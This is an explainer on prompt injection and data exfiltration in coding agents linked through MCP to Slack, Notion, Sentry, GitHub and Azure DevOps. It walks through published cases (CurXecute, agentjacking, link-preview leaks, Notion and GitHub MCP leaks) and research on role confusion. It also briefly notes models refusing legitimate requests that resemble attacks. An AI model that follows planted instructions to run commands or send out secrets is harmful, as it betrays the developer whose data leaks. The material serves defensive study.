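# Prompt injection and data exfiltration in coding agents connected to Slack, Notion and similar services through MCP

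## How a coding agent connects to Slack and Notion, and what prompt injection is

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read and edit files, run commands and call tools. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent edits the code, runs the tests and corrects what fails. Much of the information it needs is outside the code. The description of a new feature may be a page in Notion, where many companies keep their documents, and the discussion about it may be a thread in Slack, a workplace chat service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications discover and call tools that other programs and services offer. Through MCP, an agent can read the page and the thread directly, so the developer doesn't have to copy them in.

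This connection creates a security problem because many people, including some outside the company, write in these services, and a language model cannot reliably separate text it should obey from text it should only read. An outsider who gets a few sentences into a Slack channel or a Notion page may be able to steer the agent, which security researchers call prompt injection. If the agent also has access to private data and a way to send it out, the outsider may obtain the data, which is called exfiltration.

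### The protocol and its spread

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic, which released it as open source in November 2024. Anthropic said in its announcement that every new data source needed a custom connection to each AI application, and that one shared protocol would replace these connections. A ready-made server for Slack was among the first that Anthropic published. Slack announced its own official server in February 2026.

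The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now looks after the protocol, which has more than 2,500 contributors according to Soria Parra and Delimarsky's *Two Years of MCP Builders* (2026). Faisal's *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, the software kits for building MCP clients and servers had over 700 million downloads a month in November 2026, up from roughly 90 million a year earlier. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, because an automated build can fetch the same kit many times a day, and tool calls are closer to actual use. ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), though the foundation gives no absolute number. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*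 (2026) reports that Claude's directory has over 950 servers and that millions of people use them every day.

Coding agents account for a good part of this traffic at PostHog, which sells analytics to software teams. According to PostHog's *MCP leaderboard*, Claude Code made 32% of the calls to the company's server in one week of October 2026, Cursor 10% and Codex about 5%. Coding agents' share is probably lower elsewhere, because PostHog's customers are mostly developers.

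The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) calls the protocol the "de facto standard" for communication among AI-driven services and finds that it has spread faster than its security model has developed. The current revision, dated 28 July 2026, made the protocol stateless, which means that each request carries everything the server needs to process it and no session links one request to the next. The release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also lists stricter authorization rules and a separate extension for long-running tasks.

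### Host, client and server

The architecture overview from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project divides the work among three kinds of program. The host is the AI application itself, for instance Claude Code. An MCP server is a program that offers a service's functions, such as searching Slack or fetching a Notion page, as tools. Between them sits the MCP client, the part of the host that connects to a server and passes messages between it and the model. The host creates one client for each server, so a developer who has connected Slack and Notion is running one host with two clients. (Vendors' help pages often say "client" when they mean the whole application.)

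The Slack and Notion servers are not connected to each other. Text can pass between them only through the host, where the model can take text from one server and send it to the other. This allows the agent to carry out requests like "post a summary of the Notion page in our channel", but it also means that neither service can monitor or control what happens to its text after it reaches the host.

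An MCP server can be local or remote. A local server runs as a process on the developer's machine and exchanges messages with the host through standard input and output. Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP* recommends local servers for tools that need direct access to the system. A remote server runs on the provider's computers, communicates over HTTP and typically serves many clients at once. Slack and Notion operate remote servers. Notion also has an older open-source server that users can run locally, but no longer actively maintains it.

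"Local" describes only where the server program runs. A local Notion server still fetches pages from Notion over the internet, including whatever people have written on them.

### An ordinary setup and one harmless request

Suppose a developer works with a coding agent that has access to a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. The repository contains a credential, such as a database password. The agent can run commands in a shell. It is also connected to Slack, where it can read and post messages, and to Notion, where it can read and edit pages.

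The vendors' own instructions lead to this setup, apart from the password, which is careless but common. Slack lists Claude Code and Cursor among the programs that can use its server, and Notion gives set-up steps for both and for Codex. Slack's tools can search public and private channels, read a channel's complete history and send messages to any type of conversation. Slack has separate permissions for reading and posting, so the developer could have left posting out. Notion's connection gives broader access from the start. Once authorized, the assistant can read and update whatever the developer can access in the chosen workspace.

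To connect, the developer gives the host each server's address and signs in through OAuth, a standard that lets users authorize an application to act for them at a service without giving it their password. The developer can then ask the agent to build, for example, the export feature described in the team's Notion page. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code gives a similar example with an issue tracker instead of Notion.

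Before the model can use Notion, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request to find out which tools it offers. The server returns an entry for each tool with a name, a schema of the tool's inputs, and a tool description, which is text from the server explaining what the tool does and when to use it. The host merges the entries from all connected servers into one registry. Some hosts give the model every description at the start, and others look up tools as the task requires them. Either way, the descriptions the model receives are added to the host's standing instructions and the developer's request in its context, which is all the text the model has when it chooses its next step.

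The model now chooses a tool by writing text that gives the tool's name and inputs, here a search for the page about the export feature. The host picks up this text and the client sends it to the Notion server as a `tools/call` request, so the model contacts no service directly. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them automatically. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that the client show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". The maker of the host decides how far to follow these recommendations.

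The server checks that the developer's authorization covers the request, queries Notion and returns the matches. A second call fetches the page. The host adds the result of each call, known as the tool output, to the context. The model then uses the page's text to edit the code, runs the tests in the shell and perhaps posts in Slack that the feature is ready for review.

The agent worked as intended here, but the developer typed only one sentence. Nearly all the requirements for the export, including what it should contain and how it should behave, came from a page that other people wrote.

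### Why the model can take data for an instruction

A language model takes a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Before each step, the host builds that sequence from its own instructions, the developer's request, the tool descriptions and the tool outputs so far. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes that everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", and that models cannot reliably weigh instructions by where they came from.

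The MCP server sends the Notion text to the client in a field that labels it as the result of a tool call. But MCP governs only that exchange, and each application decides how to present the text to the model. Applications usually mark where a tool's output begins and ends, and AI companies train their models to give the user's words priority over that output. Both measures help, but the marks are tokens in the same sequence as the text they enclose, and giving the user priority is a learned tendency that no other part of the system enforces.

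In SQL injection, an older kind of attack, an attacker types something into a website form and the database behind it runs the entry as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the entry to the database separately from the command so that it is never executed. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models allow no such fix, because inside a model there is neither data nor instruction, only the next token. Training models and marking text as data are attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. David C concludes that prompt injection may well never be mitigated as thoroughly as SQL injection was.

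A developer also cannot simply forbid a coding agent to follow instructions in tool outputs, because even in the harmless request, the Notion page lists tasks the agent is supposed to do. The agent has to act on the sentences about the export feature and ignore a sentence on the same page that asks for something the developer never wanted. To tell them apart, the agent has to judge what the developer intended, and an attacker can word the malicious sentence to mislead it.

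### Prompt injection and data exfiltration

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. Willison coined the term in 2022, after SQL injection, to describe the mixing of trusted and untrusted content in one context. Many people have since used it differently, to mean a user directly tricking a chatbot into an embarrassing answer. With coding agents, the user is normally the victim, and the text arrives in material the agent reads while working for that user. This form is called indirect prompt injection. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV to influence the model a recruiter uses to score applications. The applicant can do this without access to the recruiter's system.

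The attacker also does not need a fault in MCP. In the request above, every message could have followed the protocol even if the Notion page contained a planted sentence. The attack may still fail, though. Models do not respond identically each time, so the same text can fail once and work the next time.

Data exfiltration is the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it. It often follows a prompt injection, but either can happen without the other. An injected instruction may make the agent delete a page or change code without sending data anywhere, and an agent that has received no injected instructions may paste a password into the wrong channel by mistake.

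### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate outward in one agent. An attacker needs all three to steal data, because there must be private data worth taking, untrusted content to carry the attacker's instructions, and a way to send the data out. Removing one of them prevents theft but not necessarily other harm. For example, an agent that can't send anything out can still follow an attacker's instructions to damage a repository.

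The developer's setup meets all three conditions, and most of them several times over.

| Part of the setup | Private data | Text that others may have written | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository and shell | Source code, the database password | Code and documentation from outside contributors | Commands that contact the internet |
| Slack | Private channels, direct messages | Messages from guests, partners or automated feeds | Messages to a channel that outsiders can read |
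| Notion | Every page the developer can open | Pages and comments by other people | Edits to a page that outsiders can read |

Because of this overlap, removing one permission may change little. If the developer revokes the agent's right to post in Slack, data can still leave through the shell or Notion edits. If the developer moves the password out of the repository, the agent can still read the private channels. Each permission in the table has a sensible purpose, but the risk comes from their combination, which no single consent screen shows.

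Willison argues that MCP makes the combination easy to create because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. A company that finds an exfiltration route in its own AI product can close it, and Willison notes that most have done so promptly. Nobody can do the same for a set of tools that a user has put together, and the services can only warn users. Slack asks them to think carefully before connecting other servers alongside its own, and Notion points out that a connected client may send what it reads to systems outside Notion.

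A single MCP server can give an agent content from several services. Notion lets users link other sources to their workspace, and its fetch tool can then return whole Slack threads, Google Drive files and emails. An agent connected only to Notion may therefore read emails from strangers.

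## How planted text reaches the agent through tool outputs

A stranger can reach the agent by emailing an inbox that someone at the company has linked to Notion. The inbox accepts mail from anyone, and the agent opens the email with the developer's permission. Attacks through Slack, error logs and issue trackers begin in much the same way. The outsider uses the service roughly as intended, without breaking in, and the harm begins when the model acts on what the outsider wrote.

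### The route in four steps

An outsider can plant text anywhere they are allowed to write, such as a comment field, a shared channel or a bug report form, without access to the developer's computer or the agent.

The service then stores the text as ordinary content. A Slack message with an instruction for an agent has the same format as any other Slack message, and it contains no malicious code for a virus scanner to detect. The text has no effect until an agent reads it, which may be weeks later, and the outsider doesn't need to know which developer's agent will read it.

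Next, the agent fetches the planted text while doing a legitimate task. The developer asks it to summarize a channel or fix a reported bug, the model calls a search or fetch tool, and the server confirms that the developer may read the item. Developers seldom read the whole output, since avoiding that reading is part of why they use an agent.

In the last step, the model treats a sentence in the tool output as an instruction and makes another tool call with the developer's permissions. The call's possible effects depend on the agent's other tools, including those that can send data out.

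The attempt fails if the agent never fetches the item, the model ignores the sentence, or the host requires approval for the next call and the developer refuses. The outsider can usually try again, because most of these services will accept another message.

(Instructions can also arrive in a tool description. There the author is whoever runs the MCP server, which is a different problem from a stranger writing in an honest service.)

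### Who can write, and what the agent knows about the author

Most companies' Slack workspaces are closed to the public, but several kinds of outsider can still write in them. A company can invite guests, such as contractors, into selected channels, or share a channel with another company, whose employees then post from their own workspace. Automated feeds bring in alerts, support requests and form entries, often with text that a customer typed. Any full member of a workspace can open its public channels. Limiting access to members keeps strangers out at most companies, but many software projects run Slack communities that anyone can join.

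Slack records an author for every message, so an agent can often see a name beside the text, but that name is weak evidence of authority. Members can choose their own display names, and a message from an automated feed carries the feed's name regardless of who wrote the text. Even a genuine message from a colleague is not a request from the developer, and the agent usually has no list of people whose requests it should carry out.

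In Notion, a workspace member can invite a guest to a single page or open a page to anyone with the link, and can let them comment or edit. Forms let people outside the company add entries to a database. Employees also paste in text from websites and customers' emails, so a trustworthy employee may add text written by someone who isn't. Authors are harder to tell apart in Notion than in Slack because several people may edit the same page, and a guest's paragraph looks the same as the product manager's. The page's history may show who changed what, but an agent that fetches the current version has no particular reason to check it.

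Issue trackers differ in who can write to them. Anyone with a free GitHub account can normally open an issue in a public repository, comment on it, or submit a pull request (a proposed code change with a description). GitHub records each author's relationship to the project, so a program could treat text from members and strangers differently before any of it reaches a model. Fewer people can write to a company's private tracker, though it often takes in customers' bug reports.

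Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action runs Claude Code inside a repository's workflows, the automated jobs that build, test and release software. These jobs often hold secrets such as access keys. Microsoft's threat intelligence team found that the action could expose those secrets when it processed issues, pull request descriptions or comments from untrusted people, even though it could remove secrets from the environment of the shell commands it ran. Automation also makes the agent more likely to read planted text, because a workflow can start the agent whenever somebody opens an issue, without a developer asking.

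Error logs can be even more open to planted text. Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software, has to accept reports from the browsers of people who visit its customers' websites. Each website therefore contains a key that is public by design. Anyone can use it to submit reports containing text of their choosing, but not to read reports. Unlike a Slack message, a Sentry report shows no author and appears to come from a program that crashed.

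Calendars also accept text from outside, since anyone who knows a person's email address can usually send them an invitation. Block, the payments company behind the AI agent Goose, used calendar invitations in a red-team test, in which it had Goose attacked to find its weaknesses.

### Other services' content inside Notion

If a developer decides that Slack is too risky to connect, their agent may still read Slack through Notion if the two are linked. Notion's fetch tool returns only what the user's own connection to a linked source can see. This limit protects colleagues' private files from the developer, but it does little to prevent injection because it depends on who may read an item, not who wrote it. The developer is allowed to read a stranger's email to them or a guest's message in a Slack thread, so both pass the check.

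If a developer has linked an email account to Notion, anyone who can email the developer can also write to the agent. The developer may not realize this, because the consent screen names Notion, which they may think of as a place where only colleagues write. Notion advises users to treat all content that its tools return as untrusted, to review proposed actions before approving them, and to turn on confirmation for actions that change content. This advice applies to a colleague's specification as much as to a stranger's email, and a developer who followed it strictly would have to check each step by hand.

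### CurXecute: from a Slack message to a command

In July 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, reported that a Slack message could cause a command to run on a Cursor user's computer. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes the flaw, which Aim Labs called CurXecute and which is listed as CVE-2025-54135.

The attack required the user to have connected a server that fetches text written by other people, such as Slack's, and the attacker to be able to post in a channel that the agent would read. It also depended on how Cursor handled its list of MCP servers, which it keeps in a configuration file. A local MCP server is a program, so adding one to the list amounts to naming a command to run, and Cursor started new entries immediately, without asking. Abu reports that Cursor also wrote the agent's suggested edits to disk before the user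 had accepted them, so the command had already run by the time the user could reject the edit.

Cursor describes the flaw more narrowly. According to its description, quoted in the vulnerability database entry *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (GCVE, 2025), Cursor asked for approval before editing an existing file of this kind, but not before creating a new one. If so, a project that already had the file was safe from this route. Abu gives 1.3 as the fixed version, while the database lists 1.3.9, which is the safer one to rely on.

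In Aim Labs' demonstration, the command only created an empty file. A real attacker could have used the user's full privileges on the machine to steal data or install ransomware. Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July, Cursor's developers merged a patch the next day, and Aim Labs published on 1 August. Attackers had not exploited the flaw before it became public, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136 Vulnerabilities in Cursor*, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 5 August.

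The database entry has two severity scores, based on different assumptions about how an attacker gets in. GitHub, which assigned the entry's number, rated the flaw 8.6 out of 10, assuming that the attack is complex and that the attacker already has some privileges. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 9.8, assuming neither. GitHub's assumptions seem more realistic for the Slack example, since at most companies the attacker would first need a way to post in the workspace. But Abu points out that an attacker could use any server that handles outside content, such as one for an issue tracker or a customer support inbox, and for those the higher score is easier to defend.

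The patch closed the route by which an injected instruction could run a command that nobody had approved, but it did not stop the injection itself. Cursor's advisory, which SecurityWeek quotes, describes the flaw as dangerous "if chained with a separate prompt injection vulnerability". A patched Cursor still reads messages from the same people in the same channel, and an instruction in one of those messages can still influence what the agent does with its other tools.

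### Agentjacking: instructions in error reports

CurXecute depended on a mistake in Cursor that Cursor could fix. On 9 June 2026, Tenet Security, which sells security for AI agents, described an attack it called "agentjacking" in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent*. This attack needed no such mistake, so it was much harder to determine who should fix it.

Three conditions made the attack possible. Sentry accepts error reports from anyone who has a website's public key. Its MCP server passed the text of those reports to coding agents, and Tenet found that planted text could look just like Sentry's own guidance on fixing an error. The developer's agent could also run commands. When the developer asked it to deal with open errors, the agent mistook the planted text for Sentry's recommended fix and ran the attacker's code with the developer's privileges. Because Sentry's server only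 supplied the text and the agent ran the code in its own shell, a security review that looked at each tool separately could have passed both.

The code could reach cloud and GitHub credentials, the addresses of private repositories and the developer's identity. Tenet says more than 100 agents acted on injected errors in controlled testing, at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) lists Claude Code, Cursor and Codex among the affected products and gives an overall success rate of 85%, but not the number of attempts. Muncaster also reports that agents ran the code even when their prompts included instructions to ignore untrusted data, and that firewalls and the monitoring software on developers' machines had nothing malicious to detect.

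Tenet's most quoted figure, 2,388 exposed organisations, counts those whose keys accepted injected reports. Sentry accepts reports from strangers by design, and a key doesn't show whether the company's developers have connected a coding agent to Sentry. The figure therefore measures how many organisations an outsider could send reports to. The number whose agents would follow instructions in those reports is presumably smaller, and nobody has published an estimate. The agents that did run the code are better evidence that the attack works. According to CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack*, it is unclear whether anyone has used the method outside Tenet's research.

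SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says that Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June, six days before publication, and that Sentry added a content filter. The filter covers one specific string, according to VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code*, so it can do little about text with different wording. Sentry declined to go further and, according to the dev.to post *AgentJacking*, called the problem "technically not defensible" at the level of its platform. CPO Magazine reports that Sentry thinks middleware, the software between the service and the model, should handle the defence. Sentry's documentation describes the MCP server as intended for coding agents with a human in the loop, according to VPNCentral.

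Sentry has a good case on incoming reports. It can't make the key secret without losing reports from visitors' browsers. It also can't easily recognise a false report by its content, because error messages come from a wide range of programs and many genuine ones include advice on what to run or install.

The case is weaker for what Sentry sends out, because its MCP server could in principle track which parts of a reply Sentry wrote and which came from the submitted report, and present them differently. That would remove the disguise Tenet describes, but it would not fully solve the problem if agents will run code from text they have already been told not to trust.

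### A pull request in Azure DevOps

Microsoft has tried this kind of marking in the MCP server for Azure DevOps, its service for hosting code and planning software projects. The server uses a technique called spotlighting, which adds signals to untrusted text so that a model can distinguish it from its own instructions. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes a test, reported in July 2026, which found that the server applied spotlighting to the output of its wiki and build pipeline tools but not to pull request descriptions. Hidden instructions in a description could lead a coding agent to access sensitive data with the permissions of the developer it was working for.

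Developers often ask coding agents to review proposed changes, so the agents routinely read pull request descriptions. The person proposing a change may have access to a single repository, while the reviewer can open many. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad permissions acts for someone who lacks them. *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, now-deprecated guidance from the UK's environment department, Defra, lists the problem among the server's main risks. The guidance also warns that a bug report or work item could contain a destructive instruction, such as one to delete a repository.

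The gap in coverage is easy to close once someone has found it. It is less clear how much marking the description would have helped, because the test used unmarked text. That depends on how much weight a model gives to a label compared with the passage it labels.

### Why the model misjudges where text comes from

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much weight the tags around a tool's output carry inside several models. These tags are part of a set that divides the context into roles, such as system, user, assistant and tool, and each role is supposed to have a different level of authority.

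The roles began as labels, such as "User" and "Assistant", that people wrote into their prompts. Early language models continued whatever text they received, and the labels got them to produce an answer instead. Developers later turned the labels into formal tags that the program inserts and the user cannot edit, and over time they also came to use the tags to separate trusted text from untrusted text. Ye and colleagues describe this as a formatting trick that systems came to depend on.

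To test whether models use the tags to identify roles, the researchers trained simple classifiers called probes. A probe uses the numbers a model computes internally for each token to estimate which role the model has assigned to it. The training data was ordinary web text, with each passage wrapped in five different role tags in turn. Because the wording stayed the same, a probe could learn only what the tags change inside the model.

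The researchers then tested real conversations, where wording and tags normally agree. In a short exchange about gardening, the probe gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. When the researchers removed all the tags, the figure was 83%. For this passage, the writing style alone produced almost the same internal signal as the style and tags together.

In the test closest to an injected Slack message, Ye and colleagues took user-written text from 200 conversations and put it in tool tags, as if a tool had returned it. They then used probes to estimate which role four models assigned to the text. The probes gave the user role 76–88% and the tool role at most 20%, whereas they would have classified nearly all of the text as tool output if the models had relied on the tags. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion. They argue that a model infers who is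 speaking largely from how the text sounds, and usually does so even when the tag contradicts it.

The probe readings were also related to what agents did. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, the success rate was 2% where the planted command registered most weakly as user text and 70% where it registered most strongly.

Models nevertheless refuse many injections. In another of the paper's experiments, ordinary injections succeeded in at most 2% of attempts against all but one of the models. Ye and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. A model can refuse a request to upload a file of passwords because it resembles attacks from training, without detecting that the request came from a web page. Such a model would do well on a benchmark of known attacks but badly against an attacker who keeps changing the wording, a pattern they find in earlier research. It might also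 refuse legitimate requests from its own user that resemble attacks.

The probe experiments cover only four models, with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. The probes also assume that a model represents each role as a direction in its internal space. Text that sounds like a user may look the same as real user text along that direction even if the model keeps some trace of the true source elsewhere. The researchers found the same result from the early layers to the late ones, and the link between the probe results and agents' behaviour suggests that the probes capture something the models use. Neither finding rules out a trace of the source elsewhere, which better training might be able to strengthen.

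Role confusion explains some of the published cases better than others. It fits a Slack message that reads like a request from the developer. It fits the Sentry case less well, because the planted text in the Sentry reports imitated Sentry, and the agent may have correctly treated it as tool output. The agent mistakenly believed that Sentry had written the recommended fix. If Sentry had written it, the agent should have used it, since the developer had asked for the error to be fixed.

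Even a model that always respected the tags could make that mistake, because a tag applies to everything a tool returns. A Slack thread arrives as one tool output, with the manager's and the guest's messages in the same role. To treat them differently, the agent would need reliable information about who wrote each part. Sentry reports lack that information because Sentry accepts the text without identifying the sender.

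## How private data leaves through permitted actions

After a planted instruction has made the agent collect private data, the data still has to reach the outsider. The agent can send it through actions it is already permitted to take, such as posting a message, editing a page, opening a web address or proposing a code change. Each of these sends text somewhere, and the data leaks if an outsider can read it there.

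*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that this kind of theft needs no malware and is hard to detect because each operation looks legitimate. An agent that reads a file and then opens an issue has done two ordinary things, and only the movement of data from the file to the issue reveals the theft. The catalogue also lists slower routes, in which an agent may write private data to a log that an attacker reads later, or combine details that are harmless on their own into something sensitive.

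### Messages and shared pages

The simplest way for an agent to leak private data is to post it in a conversation that includes an outsider. Slack's official MCP server lets an agent send or schedule messages, start new channels and group conversations, upload files, and write lists and canvases (Slack's shared documents). If the agent posts in a channel that the company shares with a customer, the customer can read the message immediately. Adding private data to a Notion page also exposes it if a guest, or anyone with the link, can open the page.

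An attacker can receive private data through a service the agent already uses, without running a server. Underhill reports that in the Azure DevOps test described earlier, the agent opened a pipeline and read confidential wiki text in a project closed to the outsider, then posted the text to the outsider's pull request. A list of approved internet addresses would not have stopped this, because the agent had to contact Azure DevOps for the review anyway. Microsoft has acknowledged the problem.

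### Link previews: Anthropic's archived Slack server

When someone posts a link in Slack, a preview of the page usually appears below it. To make the preview, Slack's servers request the page from the linked site, and the site's owner can see the full address they requested. A web address can hold almost any text, such as the search terms normally included in the address of a search results page. If an agent puts private data into a link, the site's owner receives the data as soon as Slack fetches the preview. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains that a preview makes the same type of request as a click, so the data can leak even if nobody clicks the link.

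Slack calls this unfurling and, according to its *Unfurling links in messages*, does it by default for all links that users and apps post. Security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, had described the general danger in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*. In June 2025 the blog reported a specific case in the Slack server that Anthropic had published as one of its first examples of MCP.

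Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes two demonstrations. In one, a developer asked Claude Code to analyse a source file containing planted text, and the agent leaked a secret key from the developer's local settings. In the other, a user of Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, asked the agent to summarise a document and post the summary to the team, and it leaked the latest message from a different Slack channel. Both times, the agent leaked the data in a link it posted to Slack.

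The leak worked even when the server had permission to post in only one private channel. A developer might reasonably let an agent post there without asking each time, since only colleagues can read the channel. The agent posted only in that channel and no outsider saw the message, but the restriction didn't limit which addresses Slack would contact because of the post.

Rehberger reported the flaw to Anthropic on 27 May 2025, and Anthropic archived the server two days later. It is unclear whether the report was the reason. By then, Anthropic had stopped maintaining many of its example servers and did not plan to fix security flaws in them, so it issued no patch, and Rehberger did not expect it to publish an entry in the public vulnerability database. Developers were still downloading the server more than 14,000 times a week. According to the advisory, this suggests there may be tens of thousands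 of vulnerable installations, though downloads are a poor guide to actual use.

Slack lets an app turn off link previews for each message it posts. One setting covers ordinary pages and another covers images, video and audio, so the server has to turn off both. With both off, Rehberger's test no longer leaked anything, but colleagues also lose previews of legitimate links in the agent's messages. The advisory suggests that a server could keep previews off by default and allow them only for approved sites.

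Anyone still running the archived server has to make this change themselves or move to another server. Slack now advises developers in its documentation to consider disabling previews for messages that a language model writes, but it does not say in its overview of the official MCP server whether messages sent through that server get previews.

In early 2026, a public test page run by PromptArmor, a company that assesses the security of AI products, showed that other combinations of agents and messaging apps had the same weakness. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* reports that Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio leaked data, as did Slack with certain bots. Intelligibberish's *Link Previews Are Leaking Your Data to AI Agents Without a Click*, a second-hand account, names Cursor's Slack bot among those that leaked and lists Anthropic's Claude app in Slack as safe.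 Visitors chose what to test and could say which agent was responsible, so the results identify some unsafe combinations but can't show how common they are.

Even a message sent only to the user can leak private data. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes a case from May 2026 in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. The emails could contain images stored on outside sites, and when the user opened an email, their mail program requested those images. An attacker could use the requests to obtain download links for the user's files.

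### Web search and page edits: two cases in Notion

Many agents have a tool that searches the web or fetches a page. Every request from such a tool sends data out, though developers tend to think of these tools as a way to bring information in. The search company receives the query, and the owner of a fetched site receives the URL, which can carry private data just as a previewed link can.

Notion released version 3.0, with built-in AI agents, in September 2025. The next day Willison wrote about an attack found by Abi Raghuram of the security company CodeIntegrity. The attack required a user to give the agent a PDF containing hidden text, and the agent needed access to private pages and web search. In *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*, Willison reports that the demonstration agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, read a list of clients and collected each company's name and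 the yearly subscription revenue it brought in. The agent sent the data out through the search tool, which accepted a web address that the agent had composed.

This case involved Notion's own agent working inside Notion, with no coding agent or MCP connection. A coding agent that can read Notion and fetch web pages works under similar conditions. In *Abusing Notion’s AI Agent for Data Theft*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier described the case as an instance of the lethal trifecta and added that combining its three capabilities is "basically the point of AI agents".

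Notion's help page on prompt injection now lists several measures against this kind of leak. Administrators can turn off web search for the whole workspace or require permission before agents visit websites, and they can restrict which addresses agents may reach. Users have to approve suspicious links. Notion also says it has improved its detection of hidden commands in uploaded files, but acknowledges that no system protects perfectly. Data can therefore still leave this way unless a company gives up web search. A company that keeps it relies partly on Notion to recognise suspicious links.

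PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes an attack that the company disclosed in January 2026. A user uploaded a job applicant's CV and asked Notion's AI to update a hiring tracker. Hidden text in the CV caused the AI to add an image from an outside site to the page, with the tracker's contents in the image's address. The user's browser requested the image as soon as the edit took effect, which sent the contents to that site, so turning off web search would not have prevented the leak. The data included salary expectations, feedback on candidates and the company's diversity hiring goals.

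Notion asked the user whether to trust the outside site, but only after saving the edit, so the data had already gone whatever the user answered. Cursor had made a similar mistake in the CurXecute case, acting before the user answered, which made the approval step useless.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a company that handles vulnerability reports for other firms. The report was closed as "not applicable" on 29 December, and PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January. Notion contacted PromptArmor the same day, explained that HackerOne's staff had assessed the report before it reached Notion, and deployed a fix that night. The fix covers edits to documents. PromptArmor had also found that the assistant in Notion Mail could leak data through images in email drafts, but its timeline lists no fix for that.

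A stricter design for a fetch tool does not let the model compose addresses at all. Anthropic's tool for Claude's chat application followed this rule and opened addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, July 2026) reported that Ayush Paul had found a gap in the rule. The tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched, and someone who controls a page also controls its links. Paul used such links to obtain a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by removing the tool's ability to follow them. The rule appears sound, since the attack depended on an exception to it.

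### Public repositories: the GitHub MCP case

Anyone can read a public repository, so an agent that writes private text to one publishes it. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed how GitHub's official MCP server could be used to do this. In its demonstration, the user had a public repository, where anyone could open an issue, and several private ones, and the agent had access to all of them through one connection.

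The attacker only had to open an issue in the public repository and wait. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, the agent read the planted one, fetched material from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) lists what became public, including details of the private projects, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary. (Invariant Labs had set up the repositories for the demonstration.)

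The agent was Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. By default it asked the user to confirm each tool call, so the user could refuse the pull request. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking individual actions. This is understandable, since reviewing open issues can involve dozens of harmless calls.

The attack needed only one service because, as Willison points out in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, GitHub's server provides all three parts of the lethal trifecta by itself. The attack also didn't depend on a bug in the server's code. The user had authorized both reading private repositories and opening pull requests, which is why Invariant Labs argues that GitHub alone cannot fix the problem with a patch.

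Invariant Labs recommends letting an agent use only one repository per session, a rule that its own commercial product can enforce. The rule would have stopped the demonstration, because the agent had to read one repository and write to another. It would also stop some ordinary work, such as changing a library and the application that uses it in one session. Because it covers only repository actions, it would not prevent an agent from copying private code into a Slack message.

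GitHub has since made three changes that each block part of the route. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its remote server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, access keys and similar secrets, and block any call that contained one unless the user chose to proceed. GitHub's current documentation lists this protection as on by default. A scanner can recognise an access key by its format, but a salary or a plan to move abroad has no fixed format, so the scan would probably have let through everything that Invariant Labs listed. GitHub acknowledges in its announcement that the scan won't stop leaks of other kinds of data.

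The other two changes limit the text that reaches the model. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) introduced a filter, on by default, that removes invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests before the model reads them. The filter makes it harder to hide an instruction from human reviewers, but it does not remove visible text. At the same time, GitHub added an optional "lockdown mode" for public repositories, which keeps the model from seeing text written by anyone who lacks permission to change the code.

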